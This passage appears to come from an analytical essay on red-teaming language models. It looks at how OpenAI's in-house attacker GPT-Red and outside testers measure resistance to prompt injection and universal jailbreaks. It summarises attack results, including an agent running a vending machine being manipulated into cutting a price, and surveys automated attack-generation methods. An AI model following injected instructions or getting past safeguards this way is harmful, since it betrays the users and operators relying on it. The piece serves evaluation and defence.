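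The competition also had ties to OpenAI. According to Dziemian and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff, OpenAI was one of the companies that helped design the scenarios, and each participating company received the attacks on its own models. Wallace and colleagues list the competition's attacks as held out, so GPT-5.6 was presumably not trained on them. OpenAI also used Tensor Trust, a public set of attacks from an online game, to test resistance to direct prompt injections. Tensor Trust comes from outside the company, but it is also a fixed set, and the other five sets in that comparison came from OpenAI's own attackers.

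Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes different results for the three GPT-5.6 models, from an indirect prompt injection benchmark that OpenAI did not run.

| Model | GPT-Red's success rate per attempt | Chance of a success within 15 attempts, other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

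The order is reversed on the other benchmark, where Luna was by far the easiest of the three to attack, though it was the hardest for GPT-Red. The two columns measure different things, and a model whose failures are spread over many scenarios does worse when attackers get 15 attempts, but this can't explain the whole difference. Even if failures were spread evenly over all scenarios, a 2.94% chance per attempt would give at most a 36% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts. Luna must therefore have failed more often per attempt on the other benchmark than against GPT-Red.

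GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new OpenAI model, but on the other benchmark attacks succeeded against Sol almost as often as against GPT-5.5 (20.0% and 20.8%). A single attempt on that benchmark succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, close to GPT-Red's 3.77%. GPT-Red's result for Sol was therefore not unusually favourable, but GPT-Red was a poor guide to how Sol compared with other models.

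The benchmark results come from Anthropic, a competitor whose own model came first. But OpenAI's later figures for Sol are worse. On 1,810 attacks from contests run by Gray Swan, the company behind the 2025 competition, the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI trained Astra with more of the same method, and GPT-Red's success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold improvement. If each of the 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test had the same independent chance of success, the improvement there was about 3.5-fold. Both tests show progress, but it looks much larger when the attacker is the one the models trained against.

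We would expect this if training against GPT-Red mainly fixed the weaknesses that GPT-Red can find. But Gray Swan selected its attacks from contestants' submissions, so they may be harder to resist. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI could sort the attacks that still work on Astra by type and count the types that GPT-Red never produces, like the new finds in the example with the fourth tester.

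Only one check in the table was done by outsiders who could adapt their attacks, and it concerned a different risk: universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for these jailbreaks. The best one they found initially succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI's fixes reduced this to zero. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours.

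The institute's experts had help that real attackers would not have, such as access to the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. But OpenAI could give its own attackers the same access, so access alone probably doesn't explain why the institute found jailbreaks that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI has not published a comparable prompt injection test of GPT-5.6, in which outside experts attack the finished model over several rounds.

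### Why developers still need in-house attackers

Training a model to resist attacks takes far more examples than people can easily supply. The 2025 competition lasted three weeks and produced 8,648 successful attacks across models from many companies. An automated attacker can produce new attacks for as long as training continues, and can start on a new model before outsiders have access to it.

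In-house attackers can also get more information about the model they are testing. GPT-Red often had access to a defender's complete response to a draft attack and the probability of each word in it. Companies may be reluctant to give outsiders this much access to an unreleased model. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that criminals can't use GPT-Red's skills.

GPT-Red has found weaknesses in real systems. It attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its assigned goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. OpenAI also reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct prompt injection. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 at rates that reached 95% or more, but on Sol less than 10% of the time. Outside researchers found the same class at about the same time, so GPT-Red's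 history did not keep it from finding an attack that outsiders could also find.

In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for people. The comparison favours GPT-Red somewhat, because anyone could enter the competition, and participants divided their time among 13 models whose names they did not know. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not necessarily better than people in every respect, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it does not consider.

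An in-house attacker is a good source of training material, but a developer needs a different attacker to test the result. When OpenAI tested Astra, half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that had not supplied training data. Another test used attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. Astra did well on both kinds of test, but these attackers were still OpenAI's own, so they may miss the same weaknesses as the attackers used in training.

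### Attackers from other families

A model from another developer is an obvious candidate for an outside tester, but most of the evidence concerns which models an attacker is trained against, not which model it was built from. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained attackers to jailbreak models over several turns of conversation. An attacker trained only against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did well against a Qwen model but less well against a Llama model. Another attacker, trained against both gpt-oss and Llama, succeeded 89.6% of the time against Qwen, the best result on a model family not used in the attacker's training.

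Practising on several model families therefore seems to teach an attacker more general methods, although the Qwen model may also have been an easy target. Adding other models costs little when they are open, since the developer can run them on its own computers.

Building the attacker from another family's model is less well tested. Such an attacker may also be less independent than it seems, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. But it can be useful without matching GPT-Red's overall success rate. As with the fourth tester, its value depends on how many of its successful attacks are of kinds that the in-house attacker missed.

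### New attackers for a finished defence

GPT-Red finished its training before GPT-5.6 existed. During the test it could try draft attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but its weights did not change. OpenAI could freeze GPT-5.6 and train GPT-Red further against it, or train a new attacker from an earlier starting point. A success rate that stayed low would be much better evidence of robustness than the 3.77%. The defended Go programs repeatedly failed this kind of test.

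Repeating all of GPT-Red's original training for every release would be expensive. Continuing to train the existing attacker should cost less, but it is more likely to yield variations on attacks that GPT-Red can already produce. Starting from an earlier version or a different model costs more but gives a better chance of finding different attacks.

### Human testers

The 2025 competition paid $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 per successful attack, not counting staff and the cost of running the models. For every model, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks. Many of these attacks could have exploited the same weakness, so the total doesn't show whether participants kept finding new ones. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the number of entrants overstates how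 many different approaches participants tried.

Experts are more expensive, but they can study a particular model and change their approach when it fails. The UK AI Security Institute's results are the best evidence here that experts find weaknesses a large automated search has missed.

Human testers can lose their independence too. OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations to test GPT-5.6 for over a month. It has long worked with its testers, which it says lets them build up knowledge of its models and safeguards over many launches. This saves time, but a team that uses the same techniques at every launch may stop looking for weaknesses elsewhere. Its earlier findings also help shape the defences it later tests. Replacing some of the testers each time would keep much of the experience while adding people who start from different assumptions.

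### Rewarding attackers for novelty

Another approach is to make an existing attacker search more widely. Curiosity-driven red-teaming, which Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewards an attacker for writing prompts unlike its earlier ones. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced the same year, sorts attacks into a grid, for example by type of harm and style of attack. A language model rewrites stored attacks, and the method keeps the most effective attack in each cell.

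Methods that produce more varied attacks can produce fewer successful ones. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) compared several methods and found that the successful attacks from Rainbow Teaming, and from the 2025 method Jailbreak-R1, were relatively varied but few. *Stable-GFlowNet* builds on generative flow networks, which are meant to produce each attack in proportion to its reward instead of always favouring the best. If one approach worked 20% of the time and another 10%, an attacker that did this exactly would use the weaker one for a third of its attacks. Earlier versions were unstable in training. The new one found many different successful attacks, including against a model it had not trained on.

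*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) presents a method that learns which combinations of instructions to give an attacker. When the researchers applied the method to a different target without retraining, two versions had success rates of 31.2% and 55.5%, which were 86% and 98% of their original rates. Rainbow Teaming had a success rate of 24.4%. The attacks also stayed about as varied as before, so the method had learned more than the weaknesses peculiar to one model.

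These methods cost less than hiring people or training a second attacker, but they only widen the search among attacks the attacker can already produce. A grid contains only the categories somebody chose, and a reward for unusual prompts can't make a model write something it has almost no chance of writing. In the opening example, a perfect novelty reward might help each of the three testers find all 800 visible weaknesses instead of 700, but together they would still miss the other 200.

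### Disclosing where testers come from

If a developer discloses the lineage of both the model and its testers, outsiders can judge how much weight to give a good result. They need to know which model each tester started from, which models it trained against, and whether the developer used its attacks to train the model it now tests. Collecting this information takes little effort, though companies may consider some of it commercially sensitive.

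Current system cards disclose only part of the history that a red team shares with the model it tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that training included "synthetic data generated by other models" but does not name them. It also says that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. The training data section of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card names no other models. OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to the card in August, describing GPT-Red as a tester but not mentioning that it had also supplied attacks for training.

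Wallace and colleagues do disclose this, along with GPT-Red's starting model and the models it trained against. Their paper therefore shows that GPT-5.6 had practised against its tester, but someone who read only the system card's passage would probably assume that the two were separate. Developers can't disclose links they don't know about, such as another model's writing in text collected from the web. Disclosure also doesn't find weaknesses by itself, so it is mainly useful for showing which results somebody else needs to check.
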